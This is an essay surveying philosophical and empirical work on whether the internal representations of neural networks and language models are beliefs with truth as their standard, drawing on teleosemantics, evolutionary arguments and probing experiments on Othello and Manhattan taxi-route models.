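# Whether the internal representations of AI systems are beliefs that aim at truth

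## What it means to say that belief aims at truth

A belief is a state in which someone takes something to be the case, such as that it is raining or that Paris is in France. Many philosophers add that belief "aims at truth", meaning roughly that a false belief has failed as a belief. This idea now also bears on artificial intelligence, because researchers find structures inside AI systems that seem to stand for features of the world, and nobody has settled whether any of them are beliefs.

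Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain the idea that belief aims at truth by contrasting belief with imagination. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake. But if they believe it, their belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it helps them by giving them more confidence in the kitchen.

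Belief and imagining are both representations, meaning internal states that stand for some condition of the world and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. They differ in their standard of correctness, which is what a state must meet to avoid being defective as a state of its kind. The standard for belief is truth, and imagining has no such standard. Hofweber and colleagues, a philosopher and three computer scientists, use this difference to question whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have beliefs. They grant for the sake of argument that the models represent the world, which is the subject of an older dispute. A model might represent the world well and still believe nothing, because none of its representations has truth as its standard.

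Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit, because a belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire calls for a change in the world. For example, a cook who believes the fridge is full should drop the belief on finding it empty, whereas a cook who wants it full should go shopping. This difference does not fully explain belief's aim at truth, though some think it does, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, point out that a person who assumes something for the sake of argument also regards it as true, and not as something to bring about. They call the attitude that belief, assumption and imagination share "acceptance". Direction of fit distinguishes acceptance from desire, but it does not distinguish belief from assumption or imagination. So a researcher who shows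 that some state in a network describes the world, and does not set a goal, has not yet shown that it is a belief.

### Norm, function or purpose

The phrase "belief aims at truth" goes back to the British philosopher Bernard Williams. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant several modest things by it in 1973: that we assess beliefs as true or false, that believing something is believing it to be true, and that "I believe it is raining" is a qualified way of claiming that it is raining. Later writers have wanted a single feature that makes something a belief, and they disagree about what kind of feature that could be.

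Some philosophers take the aim to be a norm. Ralph Wedgwood compares it to the rules of chess, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as a chess move only if the rules of chess apply to it. In the same way, a state counts as a belief only if it is correct when true and incorrect when false. A false belief is still a belief because the norm applies to it, even though it doesn't meet the norm.

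The main evidence that a norm of truth governs belief comes from how people make up their minds. A passenger who asks whether to believe that the plane will land safely ends up asking whether it will land safely, and answering the second question settles the first. Shah and Velleman call this transparency. Imagining is different, because whether it is raining does not settle whether to imagine rain. Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, argues that truth cannot be an optional goal of deliberation about what to believe. If it were, the passenger would need a further premise, that believing the truth about this flight is good, and no such step occurs. Shah and Velleman explain transparency by including the standard of correctness in the concept of belief, so that anyone who asks whether to believe something is already asking about a state that is correct only if true. Others doubt that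 a norm can explain transparency. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that the most plausible norm on deliberate belief does not explain it, and Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, argues that it is too invariable to be a case of people following a norm.

On the norm reading, whether a system without intentions has beliefs may not be entirely a factual question. Shah and Velleman do not require every believer to deliberate, but they hold that calling a state a belief both describes it as an acceptance that some mechanism regulates for truth and applies the standard of truth to it. They regard applying that standard as taking a stand, not as adding a description. They imagine a philosopher who has long seen a colleague as an adversary. This view has survived a few chances to prove false, but it could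 be either a belief or a useful fantasy that spurs the philosopher to work. They think no fact settles which it is, and that the philosopher has to decide whether to hold the view to the standard of truth. If they are right, inspecting a network could not fully settle whether it has beliefs. It could still show whether the network has acceptances that something regulates for truth, which they suspect is what psychologists study.

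Velleman earlier held that a belief is an acceptance controlled by mechanisms designed to track the truth, as Glüer and Wikforss (2013) reconstruct his account in *Aiming at Truth*. Sometimes the believer's own intention controls the acceptance, but more often automatic processes such as perception do. "Designed" here refers to the effects for which selection favoured the mechanism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Peter Railton as also placing the aim in the nature of belief and not merely in our concept of it.

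This functional reading suits machines best because a system without intentions can still have a history, and the makers of a trained network usually know what they trained it to do. Hofweber and colleagues reason similarly, using what training optimised to work out what a model's internal states are supposed to do.

Taken literally, however, an aim is somebody's purpose. In 2006 Steglich-Petersen proposed that to believe a proposition is to accept it with the purpose of getting its truth-value right, just as hiding something involves the purpose that somebody will not find it. Read strictly, this rules out every system without purposes, and also most human beliefs, since a person can see that there is a cup on the table without having any purpose. Steglich-Petersen therefore extended the proposal, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A state with no intention behind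 it can count as a belief if it is to some degree conducive to the aim that a person deliberately forming a belief would have. Under this extension, a network's state might qualify, whatever its history, if it works the way an honest inquirer would want a belief to work.

David Owens has objected that purposes are the wrong model for belief's aim. A guesser has truth as a purpose, can weigh it against other purposes, and can choose when to stop thinking and guess. Someone offered a large reward for believing that it is not sunny cannot weigh the money against the evidence in that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the replies that belief's aim does compete with other aims, and that guessers have more control because guessing is an act while belief is a state. The separate dispute over whether belief aims at truth or at knowledge matters less for machines, since a false state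 misses the aim on either view.

### Whether false belief is a fault, and whether wishful belief is belief

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that there is anything wrong with false belief as such. He gives the example of someone with a false belief about the number of blades of grass on a lawn, which will never matter to anything. In another example, an untreatable cancer runs in John's family, and John has it but feels well and believes he is healthy. He skips the test and so avoids the distress of knowing. Papineau says that neither person has done anything wrong. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about diseases, but that is an ordinary moral duty, like the duty to drive carefully, and not one special to belief. We would call John's belief unjustified, but that doesn't show he has done wrong. Similarly, chess players call a move "best" because it serves winning,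 which gives a player with no reason to win no reason to make it.

Defenders of a norm can answer that correctness need not be an "ought". Some treat it as a kind of goodness, others as an ideal. For machines, though, it matters more that Papineau still accepts a sense in which beliefs aim at truth. On his account, their biological function is to carry information about the environment so that desires can select actions that will work. A heart that pumps badly is defective as a heart, even though nobody has broken a duty. Papineau's argument is compatible with a standard of this kind, and the contrast between believing and imagining that one is the head chef can be based on it.

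Glüer and Wikforss have also argued that a norm of truth cannot guide belief. To know whether "believe this only if it is true" permits a belief, a person must first decide whether the thing is true, and by then they already believe it. Papineau, though he opposes the norm, replies that it can guide people indirectly, through advice such as considering the alternatives or checking that their informants are experts.

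Glüer and Wikforss also have a deeper objection to the functional reading, which they illustrate with the philosopher Donald Davidson's "swampman", a being that behaves exactly as we do but lacks the relevant history. If having beliefs depends on history, this being has none, which they find unacceptable. They add that we know little about what our own minds were selected for. Velleman thought introspection could help, because when we notice a gap between a belief and the truth, the belief starts to weaken. Glüer and Wikforss answer that this only shows how beliefs behave, and that a system that evolved for practical success might behave the same way. They would define belief by its role in reasoning and action, without adding an aim.

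For AI systems, ignorance about design is less of a problem when engineers chose the objective, but the swampman becomes a realistic case. Two networks could have identical weights, one because it was trained and the other because somebody typed them in. On a strictly historical view, only the trained network could have beliefs. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to consider what a state does as well as where it came from.

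People also believe flattering things about themselves because they would like them to be true, and these wishful beliefs are still beliefs. Steglich-Petersen notes that such influences on belief do not look like evolutionary accidents, since they have benefits such as a positive self-image or quick and cautious reactions. Velleman's answer was that a biased belief has strayed from the truth, and only something that tends toward the truth can stray from it, which a fantasy does not.

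Shah posed a dilemma about how strongly belief must be tied to truth. A weak tie allows for wishful belief but doesn't explain why people deliberating about what to believe consider only what is true. A strong tie explains this but rules out wishful belief. Velleman conceded the point, and his joint paper with Shah combines a mechanism that ties belief weakly to truth with a norm that applies only when someone uses the concept of belief. Steglich-Petersen thinks the concession was unnecessary, because belief can be loosely regulated for truth in general and still strictly regulated for truth in conscious deliberation.

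A harder case, raised by Glüer and Wikforss, is that some wishful beliefs may come from protective mechanisms that never had much to do with truth. Velleman had said that a person who claims to be Napoleon has a fantasy instead of a belief. That may be right about Napoleon, but it seems implausible to say the same of ordinary vanity. The exact threshold is unclear, but it seems safe to say that false states, even systematically false ones, do not show that a system lacks beliefs. A state that no amount of plain evidence could shift, however, would be hard to call a belief at all.

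### Four ways to be connected with the truth

Much confusion about AI and truth comes from running together properties of different things.

- *True outputs* are sentences that happen to be true, whatever produced them. A dictionary contains plenty of them.
- *Truth-tracking states* in fact vary with how the world is, whatever they are for. Hofweber and colleagues mention animal tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing.
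- *Truth-aimed states* are supposed to be true, so that being false makes them defective. A biased belief is truth-aimed and tracks badly.
- *Truth-seeking agents* act to make their representations more accurate, for example by gathering evidence.

None of these guarantees the next. Someone can have many beliefs that aim at truth and no curiosity. Vermaire (2025), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, argues that people can inquire in order to find the truth even though the inferences that end their inquiries are not guided by any aim at truth. The July 2025 US executive order on federal AI procurement uses "truth-seeking" to mean that a model's outputs are truthful.

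### What training selects

A neural network is a large calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input, such as a passage of text or an image, enters as a list of numbers, and layers of arithmetic turn it into an output. The intermediate results are the network's internal states. Training needs an objective, which measures how well the network is doing. Often this is a loss, L, which training lowers. For a network that predicts the next word, the loss on one word can be −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. This loss is about 0.69 if p was 0.5, and about 0.11 if p was 0.9. The training program calculates how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers L. The parameters θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step and ∇L is the list of slopes. The program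 repeats this many times.

In this example, L depends only on the output. Training changes an internal state only because the change improves the output, so a representation develops if it lowers the loss, whether by being accurate or in some other way. This is close enough to selection that it makes sense to speak of functions. Papineau allows that selection within a single lifetime, without genes, can give a state a function. The analogy is imperfect because training gradually adjusts one network rather than choosing among rivals.

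With that in place, three questions decide how a given system stands to the truth criterion.

1. What did evolution, learning or training select its representations for?
2. What do those representations in fact track?
3. What becomes of them when accuracy and the system's objective come apart?

Even if a system's representations track the truth well, they may have been selected for scoring well rather than for being accurate. As long as accurate representations always score best, both kinds of selection favor the same ones, and the system's performance can't show which kind occurred. The two differ only where a false or careless representation would score as well as an accurate one, or better. If training then settles on the false one, and nothing in the system tends to correct it, truth was probably never its standard. A single falsehood that scores well proves little, however, because people's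 beliefs can also be false through wishful thinking. One also has to find out whether evidence can still correct the representation.

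## Animals, whose representations were selected for survival

Natural selection shaped the brains of humans and other animals by favouring whatever helped them leave offspring. A belief helps spread the capacity behind it only if it helps the animal survive or reproduce, and a false belief may do that. Selection therefore seems to have favoured animals' representations for their contribution to reproduction, not for their truth. If that were enough to rule out belief, the truth criterion would exclude humans, whose beliefs philosophers developed it to describe.

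### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantics is a family of theories about how selection for survival could give an internal state a standard of correctness. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions. Their standard example is a frog that snaps at passing flies and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it.

Some cells in the frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves across its view. In a pond such things are mostly insects, so the firing carries information about food, as tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife. But tracks cannot be mistaken. If a large dog leaves prints just like a wolf's, only the person reading them makes an error. Likewise, when the cells fire at a pellet, this so far shows only that their firing goes with pellets as well as with flies.

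Natural selection explains how a frog's internal state can misrepresent. Ancestral frogs whose cells triggered the tongue at the right moment ate more and left more offspring, and this worked because the cells usually fired when food was present. Frogs today have this arrangement for that reason, so the firing has a function, which it can fail to perform, as a heart can fail to pump. When the cells fire at an inedible pellet, the frog's state misrepresents, because the cells are supposed to fire when food is present.

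A healthy frog can form a false representation of a pellet. *The Evolution of Misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) compares a short-sighted person, whose eyes have stopped working properly, with someone who sees a straight stick in water as bent, whose eyes are working as usual. The frog is like the second person. The frog can be working normally however often its representation is false. The paper cites Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although hardly any do.

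Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's state represents. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her view the state represents food, and a pellet makes it false. Neander looks at the detector, which selection shaped to respond to small, dark, moving things. On her view the frog represents the pellet correctly but gets no food, and it would misrepresent only if its detector fired at the wrong sort of thing, perhaps after an injury. Jerry Fodor objected that appealing to selection cannot settle which content is right, because food and small, dark, moving things occurred together in the ponds where frogs evolved. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, raise the general question of how to choose between a content that makes an animal's state sometimes false and one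 that makes it always true. The truth criterion can tolerate some of this uncertainty, because Millikan and Neander both allow for misrepresentation, though in different cases.

The frog's state can be correct or incorrect, but that is not enough to make it a belief. In the usual version of the example, the frog keeps snapping however many pellets it swallows, so nothing corrects the state, and its only use is to trigger a snap. Millikan calls states like this "pushmi-pullyu" representations, because they describe the situation and direct a response at the same time. On Papineau's account, beliefs carry information that can serve many different desires. Dretske also thought evolution was not enough. On his view, what a state represents can explain an animal's behaviour only if the animal learned to use the state because of what it indicates, as a rat might learn that a tone means food.

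Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that selection for survival does not give animals' representations the function of being accurate. Biological functions, he says, are contributions to survival and reproduction, and accuracy as such is not one of these. An inaccurate state that led a frog to the same meals would serve it equally well. Burge still thinks animals' perceptions have a standard of correctness, but he does not think it comes from biology.

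One can reply that the heart's function is to pump blood, even though pumping also matters to selection only because it keeps animals alive. We take an organ's function to be whatever it did that explains why selection kept it. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function*, applies this account to belief and argues that selection favoured our belief-producing mechanisms for producing true beliefs. But several arguments suggest that accuracy often did not explain these mechanisms' success.

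### Nine false alarms in ten

Suppose a small animal hears a rustle in the grass, and one rustle in ten comes from a predator. Running away does the animal 1 unit of harm, through spent energy and lost feeding. Staying does no harm if the rustle was the wind, and 50 units if it was a predator. Over a hundred rustles, an animal that always runs suffers 100 units of harm, while one that always stays suffers about 500. Running is the better policy whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 50. But if the animal runs because it believes there is a predator, its belief is false nine times out of ten.

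Stephen Stich used cases like this to argue that selection can favour unreliable ways of forming beliefs. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, calls this the "better safe than sorry" argument, a name he takes from Stephens (2001), in *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?*. Following Peter Godfrey-Smith, Nanay distinguishes two meanings of "reliable". One is the chance that there is a predator when the animal believes there is, which is 10% for the animal that always runs. The other is the chance that the animal believes there is a predator when there is one, which is 100% for the same animal. Improving one usually worsens the other, and which matters more depends on the surroundings. For example, a jumpy mouse does badly where food is scarce and running burns a lot of energy.

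The example, however, specifies only what the animal does. The animal would also run if it had an accurate credence of 0.1 that there was a predator and weighed the possible losses, since the expected loss from staying is 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the loss from running is only 1. So the example does not by itself favour false belief over accurate belief. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* shows more generally that the policy that leaves the most offspring picks, for each signal, the action with the best expected outcome given that signal. An animal following this policy behaves as if it had credences, updated them on the evidence and maximised expected utility, but it need not actually do any of these things. A reflex to run from rustles could produce the same behaviour.

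The three possibilities can lead to different behavior when the harm from each action changes. Suppose the animal is now so short of food that running does it 8 units of harm. Staying still does 5 on average, so it has become the better choice. An animal with a credence of 0.1 that there is a predator stays. An animal convinced that there is one compares 8 with 50 and runs. The animal with the reflex also runs. Accurate information is more useful when the animal must act on it while the harm from each action varies, but even then it may not be worth having. Evolution could add a second reflex for hungry animals, and keeping track of probabilities may take a brain that uses more resources.

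Nanay thinks that one class of representations avoids the trade-off between the two kinds of reliability. An animal that sets out to eat an apple has to represent the apple's location to reach it, its size to grip it, and its weight to lift it. He argues that selection favours getting such properties right. The jumpy mouse can survive being wrong about cats most of the time, but it needs to be right about where its hole is.

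### Whether fitness beats truth

Donald Hoffman and his collaborators think that evolution gave us perceptions that are useful but almost entirely unlike the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help the user without resembling anything in the machine. Their main mathematical support is a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens et al., 2021).

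The theorem compares two strategies for choosing among things that an animal can sense only through a limited set of signals. Both strategies use the same senses and the same information about the payoff of each state of the world, how common each state is, and how likely it is to produce each signal. "Truth" infers from each signal the single state that most probably caused it, then chooses the signal whose inferred state has the highest payoff. "Fitness-only" averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

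Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals. Working out the probabilities from their figures gives this table.

| | Payoff | Probability given signal A | Probability given signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very healthful food | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Moderately healthful food | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Slightly less healthful food | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| Average payoff | | 5 | 6.6 |

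Signal A most probably means the food worth 4, and signal B the food worth 3. Truth therefore chooses A and gets 5 on average. Fitness-only also takes account of B's one-in-five chance of the best food, so it chooses B and gets 6.6 on average. The theorem generalises this by showing that, over all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, and so drives it to extinction in a large population, is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of signals. This lower bound is a half for five signals and 98% for 101.

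The strategy called Truth, however, is an odd example of accurate belief. It calculates the probability of each food, then considers only the most likely one. An animal that believed signal B meant a 20% chance of the best food, and chose accordingly, would also get 6.6. The theorem shows that discarding accurate probabilities lowers an animal's payoff, as in the rustle example.

Prakash and colleagues would not accept this reading. They regard perception as inference within the animal's own space of representations, and describe both strategies as inferring states of the world only to compare the two strategies. As long as the payoffs stayed the same, an animal could store just the two averages, 5 and 6.6, and carry no information about the foods. They reply that when payoffs change, the theorem still holds at each moment. But to work out new averages from new payoffs, the animal needs the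 probabilities of the foods, which is the information about the world that it was supposed to do without.

Another weakness is that the proof calculates its figure by treating every pairing of the two strategies' top-ranked signals as equally likely, even though both rankings depend on the same payoffs. When signals leave little doubt about the state of the world, the most likely state accounts for nearly all of the average payoff, so the two strategies will mostly make the same choice.

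In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an animal has more than one goal. Their example is another frog, whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. To lay its eggs, the frog only needs to see pools as good or bad, so very fresh and very salty pools could look the same. But if it also eats larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water, it has to tell the fresh pools from the salty ones.

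In their simulations, a thousand agents chose among resources numbered from 1 to 11, which each agent could see only as red or green. The researchers called an agent's perception veridical if the resources it saw as red were all numbered higher, or all numbered lower, than those it saw as green, so that colour preserved the order of the resources. Agents reproduced in proportion to the payoffs they collected, with occasional mutations. With a single payoff function, 92% of the simulations ended with non-veridical perception, much as Hoffman's group had found. With 200 payoff functions, most ended with veridical perception, and with 2,000, 97% did. The number of payoff functions mattered less than how different they were. With only two that hardly overlapped, every simulation ended with veridical perception.

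"Veridical" is used in a weak sense here, since an agent that sees only two colours knows very little about its resources. The result also depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to visual illusions, which persist even after we know they are wrong, but they acknowledge that it is controversial. If the frog could retune its vision for each goal, it could manage with one distortion for eggs and another for food.

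Dalla Riva proves more generally, in *Between Interface and Truth*, that if one way of perceiving has to serve every task, the best one distinguishes exactly those states of the world that some task requires the animal to distinguish, as far as its capacity allows. It can merge the rest without doing worse at any task. The fitness-beats-truth result is the special case of a single task. Selection therefore favors accuracy only as far as the animal needs it. Berke and colleagues suggest that a dung beetle, which may have just one use for its ball of dung, could have perceptions like those Hoffman describes.

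These results help to answer Burge. When the frog uses the same state to lay eggs and to find food, the state's accuracy about salt explains why selection kept it, and no single payoff does. Accuracy is still only a means to having offspring, but so is pumping blood, which is nonetheless the heart's function. It therefore seems reasonable to count accuracy among the functions of perception and belief in animals that pursue many different goals, and less reasonable for an animal with only one.

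### False beliefs that pay

McKay and Dennett looked for cases where selection favoured false beliefs for their own sake. They excluded false beliefs that are side effects of a useful system, and cautious policies, such as running from every rustle, that don't require the animal to believe anything false. Of the candidates they considered, only positive illusions qualified, meaning the overly favourable views that people hold of themselves and their prospects.

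If some flattering beliefs evolved because they flatter, the difficulty that Glüer and Wikforss raised about wishful beliefs is real, since such a belief has done what selection favoured it for even though it is false. McKay and Dennett's example of an imaginary alarm clock suggests an answer. The clock secretly sets itself ten minutes fast during the night to give its owner more time in the morning, which works only while the owner thinks the clock is right. A flattering belief about one's abilities probably works in the same way, because it makes people try harder only if they take it to be true. The illusion depends on a system that people can generally trust. So the standard of truth may belong to the system as a whole, and a particular belief can be subject to it even if evolution favoured that belief for being false.

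Alvin Plantinga argues in *Evolution versus Naturalism* that if unguided evolution produced our minds, they are probably unreliable, which gives us reason to distrust all our beliefs, including our belief in evolution. Boudry and Vlerick reply in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* that true beliefs are better guides to the world than false ones, and that Plantinga's account of how beliefs get their content is incoherent. If teleosemantics is roughly right, a belief's content depends partly on the conditions in which acting on it used to succeed, so our beliefs could not all be false while the behaviour they guide kept succeeding. Even Plantinga concludes only that our beliefs would be untrustworthy, not that we would have none.

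Evolution selected human brains for reproduction. If being selected for something other than truth ruled out belief, people would have no beliefs, a conclusion that nearly everyone except a few philosophers rejects. Those who argue that language models have beliefs can use the same reasoning, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) already uses theories of representational content to argue that the internal states of some models can be about the world. But this reasoning only removes an objection; it does not show that a machine has beliefs. Evolution also produced reflexes, which are not beliefs, and a learned model can be useful to a machine without being accurate. Anyone who attributes beliefs to a machine by comparing it to an animal still has to show that accuracy helps explain why training kept the state in question, and that evidence can change that state.

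## A language model trained only to predict text

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict how existing text continues. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training lowers the prediction loss described earlier. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it as a chatbot. But a model that has had only pretraining is a simple test of the truth criterion, because its training rewarded only predicting text.

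### The argument against belief

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model of this kind has no beliefs. Their argument has four premises.

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a trained model depends on what the training was meant to achieve.
3. Pretraining is meant to bring the model's probabilities close to those in the training text, and nothing more.
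4. A false representation of the world could serve that purpose as well as a true one, or better.

If premises 2 to 4 are right, a state in the model is not defective merely because it is false, so by premise 1 it is not a belief.

A model can predict text accurately using a false representation. Suppose the training text consisted entirely of sunrise times for one town. A model could predict these perfectly by representing the sun as circling the earth, which is false but simple. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a true picture of the world will usually help a model predict more. In their view, the model's representations still would not aim at truth, because truth would be only a means to predicting the text.

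Hofweber and colleagues grant that language models represent the world, but they argue that even a complete and accurate representation inside a pretrained model would track the truth without aiming at it.

Real training text also contains mistakes, so predicting it well and describing the world correctly can require different outputs. Suppose that 60% of writers complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 40% with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.85, so training would raise its probability for "Sydney" towards 0.4.

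This does not yet show that any of the better-scoring model's representations are false. The model might represent Canberra as the capital and many writers as confused, or it might represent Australia as having two capitals that writers mention in different proportions. Either version would get a loss of 0.67 on this sentence, so training on it would not favour one over the other. Training on other sentences, such as those about where the Australian parliament meets, could favour the accurate version if it predicts them better. How far pretraining favours accuracy therefore depends on how much of the text a model with false representations would predict worse.

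Hofweber and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about consistency. Contradictory beliefs are a sign that something has gone wrong in people, because the world they learn from contains no contradictions. But a pretrained model learns from text that constantly contradicts itself, so when it reproduces those contradictions it is doing what it was trained to do.

### Whether the goal settles the means

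Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a system built only to predict tokens might track the truth because doing so helps it predict. They give the example of an investor who may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about how companies will perform.

They were answering Shanahan (2022), who defends a more sweeping scepticism than Hofweber's group does in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" wants to know about the Moon landing. According to Shanahan, they are really asking the model which words most probably come next, given the text that people have written. The model treats a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring in the same way, although that sentence is about a novel. An encyclopedia contains knowledge without believing anything,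 and Shanahan thinks the same is true of a bare language model. He concludes that the model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether its sentences are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this doesn't follow. Being able to distinguish truth from falsehood might be very useful for predicting text, just as knowledge of companies is useful for making money. They don't claim that any particular model has developed this ability. In some environments accurate representations bring no advantage, so they think whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

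Their reply succeeds against Shanahan, but it is less effective against Hofweber and colleagues, who already agree that truth can be a useful means to another goal. The investor's false beliefs are defective even when they make her rich. But truth may be the standard for her beliefs because she is human, not because she pursues profit. The example shows that beliefs can serve another goal and still have truth as their standard, but not that pursuing the goal could give a state that standard.

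Evolution is a closer comparison, since it selects for reproduction but seems to have given some animal representations the function of being accurate. If that is right, premise 2 is too crude. It assumes that the standard for the training as a whole applies to every state in the model, but different states may have survived training for different reasons. A state that survived because it was accurate could have accuracy as its function, even though the training rewarded only prediction.

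### Two conditions for being about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière have an account of how training could give a state such a function. They want to know when a system's internal states are about things outside language, independently of the meaning that human readers find in them. In the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions:

1. The states stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
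2. Evolution, learning or training selected the states in a way that made carrying this information their function.

The first condition requires a causal chain from the thing represented to the state that carries information about it. For a language model, the chain passes through human writers, who saw things or heard about them and wrote them down. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on such chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

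The second condition requires that training kept a state because the information it carried was useful. This excludes most of the information in the world, such as the information that tracks in the snow carry about animals. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, meaning its immediate task. This task is within language, and it cannot by itself make any of the model's states represent the world. But a model may also acquire ultimate functions, which it fulfils by predicting tokens. For example, a model that learns to predict the moves in a board game may do so by keeping track of the board. Training would then have selected some of its states for carrying information about the board.

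In a commentary on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this argument about pretraining as tentative and most plausible in formally constrained domains such as games. They rely more on later training that rewards factual accuracy. They do not claim that language models believe or understand anything.

Their second condition is nevertheless a problem for the argument against belief. If a state has the function of carrying information about a board, it is defective when it misrepresents the board, even if the error doesn't affect the next move. Accuracy would then be the standard for that state after pretraining alone, which Hofweber and colleagues say can happen only if the text was chosen for its truth.

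It also makes their opening concession a larger commitment than it seemed. On a theory like this one, a state represents the world only if it has the function of carrying information about it. Someone who accepts the theory cannot say both that a model's states represent the world and that their accuracy matters only as a means. Hofweber and colleagues could adopt a different theory of representation. They could also say that belief takes more than a function of being accurate, which seems right, because the frog's signal for food may have that function without being a belief.

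Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would not make the concession. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models have neither. A person who says "A bat is stuck in the window" has either an animal or a piece of sports equipment in mind. A language model works on numbers that stand for tokens, and no one could tell from the numbers alone that they came from language. The same type of network can process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish. They conclude that if a language model has any implicit beliefs, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to follow which.

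They argue partly that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it refers to. That is true where the word enters the network, but each later layer adjusts the encoding based on the preceding words, so "bat" is encoded differently after a passage on cricket than after one on caves. To reach their conclusion about implicit beliefs, they also infer what the model's states are about from what its training rewarded, an inference that Levinstein and Herrmann reject. Even if the model's sentences mean nothing, its internal states might still carry information about the world and have the function of doing so.

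### Maps of a board, a city and the solar system

Researchers can study these questions in small models that learn from a world whose facts are fully known. The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from transcripts of games, without giving it the rules or any depiction of the board. They then used a probe, a small separate model that learns to read a property from a network's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of the squares with an error rate of about 2%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers edited the internal activity to fit a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using the information about the board to make its predictions.

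Good predictions alone would not have shown this. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified version of Connect 4 with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal.

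Vafa and colleagues applied a more demanding test to networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. They represented the city as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random ones. All predicted legal turns nearly every time, and 97% of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

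The new test compared two routes that lead to the same intersection. The same continuations are possible after both, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike. The network trained on random routes did this for about half of the locations tested, and the network trained on shortest routes for about a tenth. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's output, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, since adding random errors to genuine routes at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

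Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They found a separate pattern for nearly every intersection and evidence that the network encodes which streets connect them. They also replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another. The network's next turn was then right for the new location in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they used patterns for random intersections.

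The network's errors came from how it tracked the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in a small space, so their patterns overlap. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the true location became weak, and the pattern for another intersection could override it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Vafa's group had correctly measured the network's unreliability, but a network with an accurate map can still produce unreliable routes if it loses track of the taxi's location.

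The networks trained on shortest routes were different, as this table shows. It combines results from Vafa and colleagues and from Beckmann and colleagues.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turns that were legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes when about one turn in ten was replaced at random | 8% | 100% |
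| Intersections that could be read from internal activity with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |

An earlier probe had recovered the current location in 91% of examples from the network trained on shortest routes. That figure counts examples, whereas the last row counts intersections, so a network could get a high percentage of examples right by encoding busy places much better than quiet ones. Still, the network trained on shortest routes clearly had a much poorer map than the one trained on random routes.

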